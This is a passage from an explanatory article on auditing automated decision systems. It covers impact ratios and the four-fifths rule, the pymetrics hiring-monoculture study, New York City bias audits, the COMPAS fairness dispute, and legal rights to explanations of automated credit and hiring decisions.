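Talenteria (2026) told Privacy International that some variability is to be expected and that qualified human reviewers may also weigh the same CV differently. It said it had since moved to a newer language model and that recruiters could now override the scores. Manatal did not respond. The test used free trials and a handful of CVs, so it can't show how many real applicants are affected, but submitting ten copies of one CV was enough to show that the scores varied.

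It is fair to compare the software's consistency with that of human reviewers, and an employer can measure both. It could run 200 past applications through the software three times on different days and count the applicants who score above the threshold in one run and below it in another. It could then slip duplicate applications into its recruiters' piles and count the applicants who pass once and fail once. A half-point variation can change the result for an applicant who scores near 6, though not for one who scores 9. Talenteria also releases a new version about once a month, so the employer should insist on one version for a whole hiring round, or an applicant's chances may depend on which week she applied.

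### Whether a prediction can justify the decision

Wang and colleagues doubt that better testing can fix many of these systems. They object to "predictive optimization", their term for using machine learning to predict people's futures and then making decisions about them based on those predictions. The invented employer's model narrowly misses this definition because it imitates recruiters' past choices, but it would qualify if the vendor retrained it to predict attendance after six months.

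Their argument is that vendors sell such systems as accurate, fair and efficient, and that the systems fail on those terms for reasons that no technical repair removes. Two of their seven objections, mismatched target labels and unrepresentative data, arise from the training data, and another concerns unequal performance between groups. The other four are these:

- **A correct prediction may not tell anyone what to do.** A college may rightly predict that a student will drop out, but if she is moving to another city, extra tutoring won't keep her. The decision can also change the outcome, as when a higher bail amount makes reoffending more likely.
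- **Lives are hard to predict.** Some crimes happen on the spur of the moment, and no record made beforehand contains the cause.
- **A proper appeal is expensive.** People need to see their data, understand the decision and reach someone who can correct it. Paying for that uses up the savings that automation promised.
- **People adapt.** Applicants who know that software reads their CVs fill them with words from the job description, which makes the score less informative and favours those who know the trick.

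Wang and colleagues looked for each of the seven flaws in eight widely used systems, including COMPAS, HireVue's hiring software and Upstart's lending model, and found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every system. They conclude that such a system should count as illegitimate until its developer has answered every objection. They ask less of low-stakes systems, such as one that chooses who sees a holiday advertisement.

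The case for moving the burden of proof to vendors is stronger than the case that the flaws can't be fixed. Much of the evidence is partial because vendors disclose so little, and that secrecy is itself a reason to make them justify their products. Wang and colleagues cite the failure of Epic's first sepsis model as an example of the limits to prediction, but some of that failure came from how Epic built the model, and the second version has done much better. However, sepsis is a biological process, and Wang and colleagues expect social outcomes such as crime to be harder to predict.

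Defenders of prediction reply that the alternative is usually a fallible person. A working paper co-authored by the economist Mullainathan describes judges who treat similar defendants very differently and whose decisions vary from day to day. The best-known evidence is a 2018 study of bail in New York City by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and others. In their simulation, using a model to decide whom to jail could cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. Their measure of crime included failing to appear in court.

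As with rejected loan applicants, nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues partly got around this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, strict judges release 80, and cases are assigned roughly at random. The records show how the lenient judges' 90 behaved after release. The researchers set aside the ten the model would jail, those with the highest scores, and compare the remaining 80 with the 80 the strict judges released. If fewer of the model's 80 fail to appear in court, the model has chosen better than the strict judges.

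This works only in one direction, because it can't test the release of people whom even the lenient judges jailed. The larger claims about emptying jails therefore rest on more assumptions. It also evaluates everyone by the outcome that the model predicts, while a judge may have been weighing something else, such as the safety of a particular witness. Researchers are still refining the methods, and D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, welcomes newer techniques by Ben-Michael and colleagues for evaluating a system with data collected under the decisions it is meant to improve.

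The two sides also disagree about how often a decision needs only a prediction. Kleinberg and co-authors had argued in an earlier paper that many policy problems resemble deciding whether to carry an umbrella, where the forecast is enough because the umbrella has no effect on the rain. Wang and colleagues report finding no real-world problem of this kind. In bail decisions, a court could help defendants turn up, but it overlooks that option if it asks only whom to jail. The New York study is good evidence that a model can rank defendants better than judges do, but it did not compare jail with that kind of help.

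For scarce opportunities, Wang and colleagues suggest a partial lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, though they accept that this may not suit bail decisions. An employer with 300 qualified applicants and time for 60 interviews could choose 30 people by score and draw the other 30 at random from the remaining applicants. If interviewers rate the two groups about equally without knowing who was in which, the employer has little reason to keep paying for the score.

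## Measuring differences between groups

A model that predicts well enough overall can still reject one group far more often than another. The simplest way to measure that gap is to compare the share of applicants from each group that the model puts forward. An employer doesn't need to know which applicants would have done the job well, so it can run this check on the first day it uses the model.

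### Selection rates, the four-fifths rule and the z-test

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the system puts forward. Its impact ratio compares that rate with the highest rate of any group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

The four-fifths rule comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), in the Code of Federal Regulations. Under this rule, US enforcement agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

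The ratio takes no account of how many people applied, so analysts usually add a test of whether chance could explain the gap. The two-sample z-test divides the difference between two selection rates by the amount such a difference would typically vary by luck:

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ is the selection rate of the most selected group and s₂ that of the other group, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in those groups, and p is the selection rate of the two groups combined. If both groups had the same chance of selection, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time. In usual US practice, a selection procedure shows adverse impact if the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96.

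### One employer, two jobs

Suppose the hypothetical employer's 1,000 applicants are all either Black or White, and that "recommended" means scoring above the threshold.

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 240 of 300 (80%) | 210 of 300 (70%) | 0.88, for White applicants |
| Finance | 30 of 100 (30%) | 150 of 300 (50%) | 0.60, for Black applicants |
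| Both together | 270 of 400 (67.5%) | 360 of 600 (60%) | 0.89, for White applicants |

With the two jobs pooled, the model passes. In finance it fails badly, and chance is an unlikely explanation:

p = (30 + 150) ÷ 400 = 0.45

z = (0.50 − 0.30) ÷ √[0.45 × 0.55 × (1/300 + 1/100)] ≈ 0.20 ÷ 0.057 ≈ 3.5

Pooling hides the problem because the two groups applied for different jobs. Three-quarters of the Black applicants applied for warehouse jobs, for which the model recommends most people, but only half of the White applicants did. The pooled figures even make White applicants look like the disadvantaged group. But if the model had recommended Black finance applicants at the same rate as White ones, 20 more of them would have reached a recruiter.

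The two tests work best together because they can give different results. In the warehouse data, z is 2.8, so the gap between Black and White applicants is probably not due to chance, but the ratio is 0.88, which is above the four-fifths threshold.

In small samples, by contrast, even a large difference may be due to chance. If only a tenth as many people had applied for finance jobs and the model had recommended 3 of 10 Black and 15 of 30 White applicants, the ratio would still be 0.60, but z would be 1.1. Recommending one more Black applicant would raise the ratio to 0.80. An employer whose vacancies each attract few applicants may therefore have to combine several rounds of hiring for the same job before it can learn much. Combining rounds for the same job is safer than combining different jobs.

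### What pooling hid at 156 employers

Real hiring data show the same effect. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Models from a single vendor, pymetrics, screened every application.

Applicants to these positions play 12 or 16 online games, which pymetrics uses to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. It then trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role from those of random people in its database. The model therefore scores applicants on how closely their results resemble those of current staff, and recommends those who score above 0.5. The average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for people to read, so Bommasani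 and colleagues treat a missing recommendation as a rejection, though they could not see what each employer did next.

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of the Black rate to the White rate was 52.5 ÷ 58.3 ≈ 0.90, and every group's ratio was above 0.8. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published a similar pooled result and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny.

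Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, leaving out those for which fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race.

| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications that went to the positions in the previous column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
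| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The correction is necessary because anyone who runs hundreds of tests will find some gaps that are due to luck. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sets a stricter standard so that, on average, no more than 5% of the flagged positions are false alarms, or about four of the 82. The uncorrected figures still matter to an individual employer, because a regulator that investigates one position runs only one test.

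The 25.9% is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to the 82 positions, or 39,986 applications. It is often misread as a share of people. The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, gives it as 26% of Black applicants, but 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of those positions. Neither figure measures how many Black applicants the models wrongly rejected. If the models had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the rate of the most selected group, 11,513 more of their applications would have gone forward, or about 7% of all the applications Black applicants made.

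Sorting the positions into broad occupations still hid adverse impact in individual positions. In computing and mathematical jobs, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, but 8 of the 48 positions showed adverse impact. Only architecture and engineering fell below 0.8, at 0.65, and that figure is based on eight positions.

Comparing applicants by sex alone showed adverse impact against women in 17 positions and against men in one. Comparing them by race and sex together showed more adverse impact, with 44% of Black women's applications going to positions that showed adverse impact against Black women. Some of that increase occurs because the highest selection rate tends to be higher when more groups are compared, which lowers the other groups' ratios to it.

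The games contain no names or addresses, and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before release. An outside study funded by pymetrics had confirmed this practice for seven models. The remaining gaps may exist because a model balanced on the vendor's test data is not necessarily balanced on the people who later apply.

About 60% of applicants did not give their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect their results to understate the problem, because some of the people they could not classify must have applied to the same positions. They are surely right about the number of people affected, but the true share of positions with adverse impact could be higher or lower than they report, since people who withhold their race may score differently from those who state it. The results also come from one vendor's games, and models that read CVs may behave differently.

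### People rejected everywhere

A rejected applicant can usually try another employer, but this helps less if both employers use the same vendor. In the pymetrics data, 10% of people who applied to four positions received no recommendations, as did 4% of those who applied to ten.

To judge whether that is a lot, one can ask what would happen if each decision were independent of the others. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so someone applying to four typical positions would fail at all of them with a probability of about

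0.418⁴ ≈ 3%

Bommasani and colleagues did this calculation more carefully, using each position's own rejection rate. However many applications people had made, they were rejected from every position more often than would be expected if the rejections were independent. The 4% figure is the least certain, because only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions.

Part of the cause is that pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance can count against someone at several companies. In 42 cases, different employers shared the same model, so an applicant to two of them would get the same score both times.

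The researchers also ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 models. Even the least successful person got recommendations from 52 models, but people don't apply to that many jobs. When the simulation limited each person to models that shared applicants with the ones they had actually faced, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the decisions were independent.

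It is harder to say how much of this is unfair, because Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how good the applicants were, and a weak applicant would fail repeatedly even with careful human recruiters. They compared their data with an experiment in which other researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections in that experiment did match the calculation that assumes independent decisions. But those researchers had made the CVs about equally appealing, which removed one of the main reasons the same person might fail repeatedly. The comparison therefore shows that repeated rejection is not inevitable, but not how much of it the shared vendor caused. An employer can't detect any of this from its own figures, but it can ask its vendor how long scores last and whether applicants may retake the test.

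### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, bars employers and employment agencies from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has done a bias audit of the tool within the past year. The employer must also notify candidates and post a summary of the audit, including impact ratios, on its website.

For a tool that selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor reports each group's selection rate and impact ratio. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of the group that scored above the sample's median score. The groups are defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but not by age or disability. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

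The law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 complies by publishing that figure, although it may still face a claim under discrimination law.

The scoring rate can also fail to reflect the gap that applicants experience. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a test and 50 of each score above the median, so the published ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 40 highest scorers, 28 men and 12 women, the ratio at that cutoff is 12 ÷ 28 ≈ 0.43.

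Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) found this in practice in *Local Law 144*. They work for Holistic AI, a firm that performs such audits, and had data on 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company that used ten models with a pass mark of 50 out of 100. They compared the two methods for sex and for ethnicity in each model, making 20 comparisons. In three, the ratio was below 0.8 for some group at the company's pass mark but not at the median. Filippi and colleagues propose averaging the ratio over every possible threshold, which suits a vendor whose customers choose different thresholds. An employer that knows its threshold should calculate the ratio there and at any other threshold it is considering.

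### The 116 audits

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits that employers and vendors had published by early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025).

Many of the reports would give an applicant little information about the employer that posted them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers and different kinds of job, and readers often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer in question. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appear to have published some of the same underlying results for tools made by HireVue. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of the audits. The pymetrics findings suggest how much pooling could hide. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's worked example seems to merge all the data.

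If an employer has too little data from real use, the auditor may use "test data" instead, as happened in 16% of the reports. Some auditors generated applicants' scores at random, and in other test data every group had exactly the same selection rate. When the groups are large, random scores will produce impact ratios close to 1 regardless of how the tool scores real applicants.

Even so, 53% of the published audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, always in the figures for race or for race and sex combined. Auditors also interpreted the formula differently. More than half of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the comparison is with the most selected group. One auditor stated that tools had "passed", including some for which the vast majority of applicants had no recorded race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed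 a tool.

Missing information about applicants was the most common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several, these applicants outnumbered those whose race and sex were known. The law requires the auditor to report how many there were but leaves them out of the ratios.

### How far missing data could move a ratio

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much the missing people could matter. Take a group with *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and suppose that *x* more applicants did not state their race. The group's selection rate is lowest if all *x* belong to the group and the tool rejected every one of them. It is highest if all *x* belong to the group and the tool selected every one. The true rate must therefore lie between these limits:

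s ÷ (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

Dividing both limits by the rate of the most selected group gives limits for the impact ratio.

Suppose 50 more people applied for the invented employer's finance jobs without giving their race. For Black applicants, *s* is 30 and *a* is 100, and the White selection rate is 50%.

lowest ratio: 30 ÷ 150 = 20%, and 20% ÷ 50% = 0.40

highest ratio: 80 ÷ 150 ≈ 53%, and 53% ÷ 50% ≈ 1.07

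The result, which had been a clear failure, is now a range from disastrous to slightly favourable. The same calculation put the lower limit under 0.8 for 70% of the ratios in the New York audits for which the number of missing people was available.

These are extremes, and it would be odd if all 50 people were Black and the model had recommended all of them. Gerchick and colleagues also tried a milder assumption, that the missing applicants have the same racial mix as the known ones, and the share of ratios with a lower limit under 0.8 fell to 28%. In the finance example, about 12 of the 50 would then be Black. The ratio would lie between 0.54 and 0.75, so the model would fail however many of those 12 it had recommended. Gerchick and colleagues doubt the milder assumption holds in practice, since some groups may be more reluctant than others to state their race.

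The employer can do better than either assumption because it knows what the model decided about the 50 people, though not their race. Suppose the model recommended 20 of them and rejected 30, and all 50 are Black or White. In the worst case for Black applicants, the 30 rejected people are Black and the 20 recommended are White, and in the best case the reverse is true.

lowest ratio: (30 ÷ 130) ÷ (170 ÷ 320) ≈ 0.43

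highest ratio: (50 ÷ 120) ÷ (150 ÷ 330) ≈ 0.92

The range is narrower, though it still includes 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits report selection rates for people of unknown race or sex, which would let readers make this calculation. The range would narrow further if more applicants answered the question, and more may do so if the employer explains that recruiters never see the answers.

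### COMPAS and the limits of equal treatment

An organisation can compare groups by their selection rates. Once outcomes are known, it can also compare how often the model is wrong about each group and whether a given score means the same thing for each. A dispute over COMPAS, a score used to predict reoffending, showed that these comparisons can conflict.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined the COMPAS risk scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS had rated 44.9% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of the White defendants who did not reoffend. Among defendants who did reoffend, it had rated 47.7% of White defendants and 28.0% of Black defendants as low risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the scores meant much the same for both groups, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the White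 defendants with higher-risk scores went on to reoffend.

Both sets of figures were correct. The recorded reoffending rate in the data was about 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. When base rates differ like this, a calibrated score generally produces different error rates for the two groups.

In a hypothetical example, a model gives people in two groups either a high or a low score for their risk of reoffending. In both groups, 70% of people with a high score reoffend and 20% of those with a low score do, so the model is equally well calibrated for each group.

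| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| High score | 600, of whom 420 reoffend | 200, of whom 140 reoffend |
| Low score | 400, of whom 80 reoffend | 800, of whom 160 reoffend |
| False alarms, as a share of people who don't reoffend | 180 ÷ 500 = 36% | 60 ÷ 700 ≈ 9% |
| Misses, as a share of people who reoffend | 80 ÷ 500 = 16% | 160 ÷ 300 ≈ 53% |

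The developer could not have avoided this. When the two scores mean 70% and 20%, Group A can average 50% only if exactly 60% of its members get the high score, and Group B can average 30% only if 20% do. Because a larger share of Group A gets the high score, it has more false alarms and fewer misses than Group B.

The link also holds as a formula. Let *b* be the group's base rate, *v* the precision of a high score and *m* the miss rate. Then

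false alarm rate = b ÷ (1 − b) × (1 − v) ÷ v × (1 − m)

If two groups have the same precision and miss rate but different base rates, their false alarm rates must differ, because the false alarm rate depends on all three. Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2016, and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related one for scores with many levels that year. The exceptions are groups with equal base rates and models that predict perfectly.

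A developer could make the error rates equal by using a different threshold for each group, but then a high score would mean different things for different groups. US federal law also forbids employers to use different thresholds by race when hiring.

The mathematics takes the base rates as given, but they can be as unreliable as any other label. COMPAS was judged against recorded offences. If the police are more likely to catch Black people than White people for the same conduct, some of the gap between the base rates of 51% and 39% reflects policing, and a score calibrated to those records is miscalibrated for actual behaviour.

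### Choosing a measure

Since no model can satisfy every measure, the organisation has to decide which kind of unfairness would be worst in its own case. That depends on what the score leads to and how reliable the recorded outcomes are.

| Decision | Measure to put first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to interview | Selection rates and impact ratios | Past hiring decisions are a poor guide to who deserved the job, and the measure does not use them |
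| Whose benefit claim to stop | False alarm rate | Honest claimants bear the cost of a wrong flag |
| Whom to offer extra nursing | Miss rate | A missed patient goes without care |
| What interest rate to charge | Calibration | A 10% risk of default should mean 10% for every borrower |

Filippi and colleagues call the comparison of selection rates "equality of outcome" and the comparison of errors "equality of opportunity". They compare selection rates because they have no reliable record of which candidates were suitable. Auditors of hiring tools will usually lack such a record too. A lender that knows which loans people repaid can also compare errors, at least among the people it lent to.

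Calibration is the easiest of these measures to satisfy for the wrong reason. The health-care model, for example, was calibrated for cost, the label it was trained on, but not for health need. Neither calibration nor equal error rates mean much if the label is a poor match for the goal.

As with the pass level for accuracy, the organisation should choose its main measure before it sees the results, and it should publish the other measures too. A benefit office whose main measure is the false alarm rate might still find that its model misses most of the fraud in one district. That could be a reason to repair the model even if the office's priorities stay the same.

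### Objections to the four-fifths rule

The 0.8 threshold is a convention, and the EEOC, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". Several objections to the rule concern more than the number.

The impact ratio depends on whether it compares pass rates or failure rates. If a test passes 95% of men and 80% of women, the ratio of pass rates is 0.84, which is acceptable under the four-fifths rule. But the same test fails 5% of men and 20% of women, so women are four times as likely to fail. For tests that most people pass, comparing failure rates gives a fairer picture.

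Small gaps can also compound across stages. If a CV screen, an online test and a video interview each have a ratio of 0.85 for the same group, every stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.61. An employer should therefore calculate the ratio from application to job offer as well as for each tool.

A good ratio is not evidence that a tool is useful, because an employer that chose applicants at random would have ratios near 1 for every large group. The ratio also doesn't show whether the model would have treated the same person differently under another name, which name-swap tests examine.

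The rule can also lead to manipulation. Gerchick and colleagues describe a worry about "discrimination-hacking", in which someone tries several datasets or models and reports the one with the best figures. A record of every version tested would make this easier to detect.

Others object that such figures push employers towards a different kind of discrimination. Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, argues that companies have used data on their workers' race and sex to favour some groups in hiring and promotion, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). An employer that met the four-fifths rule by promoting applicants because of their race would be breaking the law. But it could lawfully respond to a poor ratio by, for example, dropping an input unrelated to the job or changing the threshold for everyone.

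The rule has lost much of its official support. In June 2026 the US Justice Department concluded that the Guidelines' approach was inconsistent with Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. In December the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding the Guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). The National Law Review had earlier reported a projected effective date of January 2027. The EEOC also voted in December to stop collecting the annual reports that New York City uses for its race and sex categories, so the city may have to write its own categories.

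Employers still have reasons to calculate the ratio. Congress wrote liability for unjustified adverse impact into Title VII, and an agency cannot repeal a statute. State laws and Local Law 144 also remain in force. The law firm Constangy, in *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines*, advises employers to continue monitoring. An employer that wants to treat applicants fairly needs to know about a ratio of 0.60 whether or not a federal agency asks.

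### Using the rule as a screening test

The four-fifths rule works best as a screening test to identify cases that need a closer look. Failing it has never settled whether an employer broke the law. According to the explanation published with the Guidelines in the Federal Register (1978), a practice with an adverse impact is illegal unless business necessity justifies it. Bommasani and colleagues stress that they can't tell whether any employer in their data acted unlawfully, because they don't know how well the models predicted performance or whether a less harmful alternative existed.

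The employer should accept a passing ratio only if it calculated the ratio for a single job, at the threshold it uses, with enough applicants in each group and few applicants whose race is unknown. If a group has fewer than about 30 people, the employer should treat the result as inconclusive.

For the invented employer's finance jobs, the ratio is 0.60 and z is 3.5. The employer can first recalculate the ratio at several thresholds and with each input removed in turn, to find the source of the gap. A lower threshold might help by sending more people of both races to a recruiter. The employer would then need evidence that the score predicts how well people do finance work, and that no equally good method has a smaller gap. Until it has that evidence, recruiters should read all 400 finance applications themselves.

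## Explaining individual scores

An impact ratio of 0.60 describes 400 finance applicants as a group. One of them, who scored 52 against a threshold of 60, will want to know why her own score fell short. An explanation that satisfies the vendor's engineers may be useless to her, so it helps to start by considering who wants the explanation and what they would do with it.

| Person | What they need to find out | What would help |
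|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether the model relies on something it shouldn't | How each input changes the score across many cases |
| Auditor | Whether the reasons given to applicants match what the model does | The ability to alter an application and score it again |
| Caseworker | Whether to rely on the score in this case | The inputs that counted most, and relevant facts the model didn't have |
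| Person refused | Whether the decision rests on an error or an unfair ground, and what would change it | The facts on record about her, how they counted, and whom to write to |

### Legal rights to an explanation

The law focuses mostly on the person refused. In the leading European case, an Austrian phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a firm that sells credit assessments, had automatically rated her credit standing as too low. The firm did not adequately explain the rating, and in February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on what explanation it owed her (case C-203/22).

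According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union on its judgment, a firm that assesses a customer's credit automatically must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate for the firm to show how far different data would have changed the result. If the firm considers part of this explanation a trade secret, it must give that part to the regulator or a court, which decides how much she may see.

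This right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation and covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have serious effects. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which the same court held that a score can itself be such a decision if the lender gives it a determining role. If the invented employer were in the EU, it would struggle to argue that a human had made the decision to reject applicants when nobody had read their forms.

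Borrowers have a broader right under the revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026. The right applies whenever the credit check involves automated processing, even if a loan officer makes the final decision. Borrowers can ask for a comprehensible explanation, give their own view, and have a person review the outcome.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers other high-risk uses, including hiring. It gives people seriously affected by a decision the right to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer about the system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide that right.

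It is unclear when people can start to use Article 86. The amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* postpones until December 2027 the rules that classify hiring and credit systems as high-risk. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026. People may therefore already have a right to an explanation of a "high-risk" system's decision, although the rule that defines such systems doesn't yet apply. The consumer organisation BEUC wants official guidelines on the article. Its *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that deployers should explain decisions without waiting for a request, and that an explanation should be good enough to support a complaint.

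American lenders have a more specific duty. When they refuse credit, they must give the applicant the principal reasons or notice of her right to them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the federal rule, under which it is not sufficient to write that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds several details:

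- The reasons must be factors that the lender actually considered or scored. More than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender need not explain how a factor counted against her. "Length of residence" is acceptable, without "too short".
- If the model refused her, the reasons must come from the model. If she passed the model and a loan officer then refused her, they must come from what the officer reviewed.
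- The factors behind a credit bureau's score do not count as the lender's reasons, even though the lender may have to disclose those too.

Much of the advice to lenders still cites two circulars in which the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, applied these rules to complex models. The later one, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), dealt with lenders that tick a reason on a sample form. According to an extract from Compliance Alliance, a lender that gave vague or overly broad reasons was breaking the law under this guidance. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The rule and its commentary are still in place, so lenders must give their actual reasons, however complicated the model.

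Regulators were still arguing about this in November 2026. The Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies in lending, and PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out that a refused borrower's rights depend on how the lender obtained her rent history. The campaign group Better Markets criticised AI guidance from the OCC, another bank regulator, for ignoring algorithms that deny credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). Colorado's new act will go further than the federal rule by making banks show customers all the data AI used to refuse them a loan or account, as Crosman (2026) explains in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*.

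### Models that people can read

It is easiest to give reasons when the model is additive, which means that it works out a contribution from each input separately and adds them up:

score = f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + f₃(time at address) + f₄(payment record)

In a scorecard, each f is a short table of points. In a generalised additive model, each f is a curve fitted to the data, so the contribution of age, for example, can rise, level off and then fall. In both, a reader can see what one input adds without knowing the others.

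Suppose a lender requires 100 points and an applicant has 85. Under the American commentary, the lender can choose its reasons for denying her by comparing her points on each factor with the average among either applicants who only just passed or all applicants.

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Difference | Average of all applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
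| Income | 20 | 24 | −4 | 32 | −12 |
| Debt | 15 | 24 | −9 | 28 | −13 |
| Time at address | 10 | 22 | −12 | 16 | −6 |
| Payment record | 40 | 32 | +8 | 36 | +4 |
| Total | 85 | 102 | −17 | 112 | −27 |

A letter that gives two reasons will list time at address and debt under one method, and debt and income under the other. Both letters are accurate and lawful. Even with a model that anyone can read, somebody has to choose what to compare the applicant with. The lender should make that choice once, in writing, instead of leaving it to the software's default.

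Researchers also found the asthma error in the pneumonia records through a readable model. In the 1990s, they trained several kinds of model on such records. A neural network predicted deaths best, but a simpler, rule-based model included a rule that linked asthma to lower risk. Nobody could tell whether the network had learned the same link, or what else it had learned, so the researchers decided against using it on patients.

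Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in 2015 with additive models and the records of 14,199 patients. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably because doctors also treated those patients more urgently. This time, though, a doctor could see each contribution on a graph and correct it by hand. That was better than deleting the asthma column before training, because the model could then have picked up part of the same effect from related inputs such as wheezing. The readable model was also no less accurate than two black-box methods. Its AUC was about 0.86 when it included interactions between selected pairs of inputs, and theirs was about 0.85.

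The doctors recognised the error because they already knew that asthma is dangerous for patients with pneumonia. Few people know as firmly what a gap between jobs implies, so a recruiter could find a similar curve reasonable.

### Rudin's argument and the replies

Rudin would use only readable models for high-stakes decisions. She objects mainly to explanations added to a black box afterwards. An explanation that matched the black box in every case could replace it. One that matches in 90% of cases is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody knows which one.

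Cynthia Rudin expects that a readable alternative to a black-box model exists in most cases. Many different models fit the same table of data about equally well, so at least one is likely to be simple. Her best-known example is a rule that predicts rearrest within two years about as accurately as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant's lawyer can see at once that the rule uses sex and object to that.

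One reply is that most of this evidence comes from tables with meaningful columns. It is much harder to build an accurate model that people can read from start to finish when the input is free text, such as a CV, or a grid of pixels, such as an X-ray. Size is a problem too. An additive model with 150 curves is readable in principle, but few reviewers will look at all of them.

People can also misjudge a model that they can read. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who saw a short, transparent model were better at predicting what it would do but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because the extra detail distracted them.

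These replies are little help to a vendor whose model scores application forms or loan files, where the inputs are already columns in a table. A buyer can ask such a vendor to train an additive model on the same data and report both models' results on the same test. The comparison would show how much accuracy, if any, the buyer would lose by choosing the more readable additive model.

### Dividing a score among its inputs

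For models that nobody can read, the most popular tools are feature attribution methods, which divide a score among the inputs. Many use a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint venture among the partners. SHAP, the software that made the method popular after 2017, treats the inputs as the partners.

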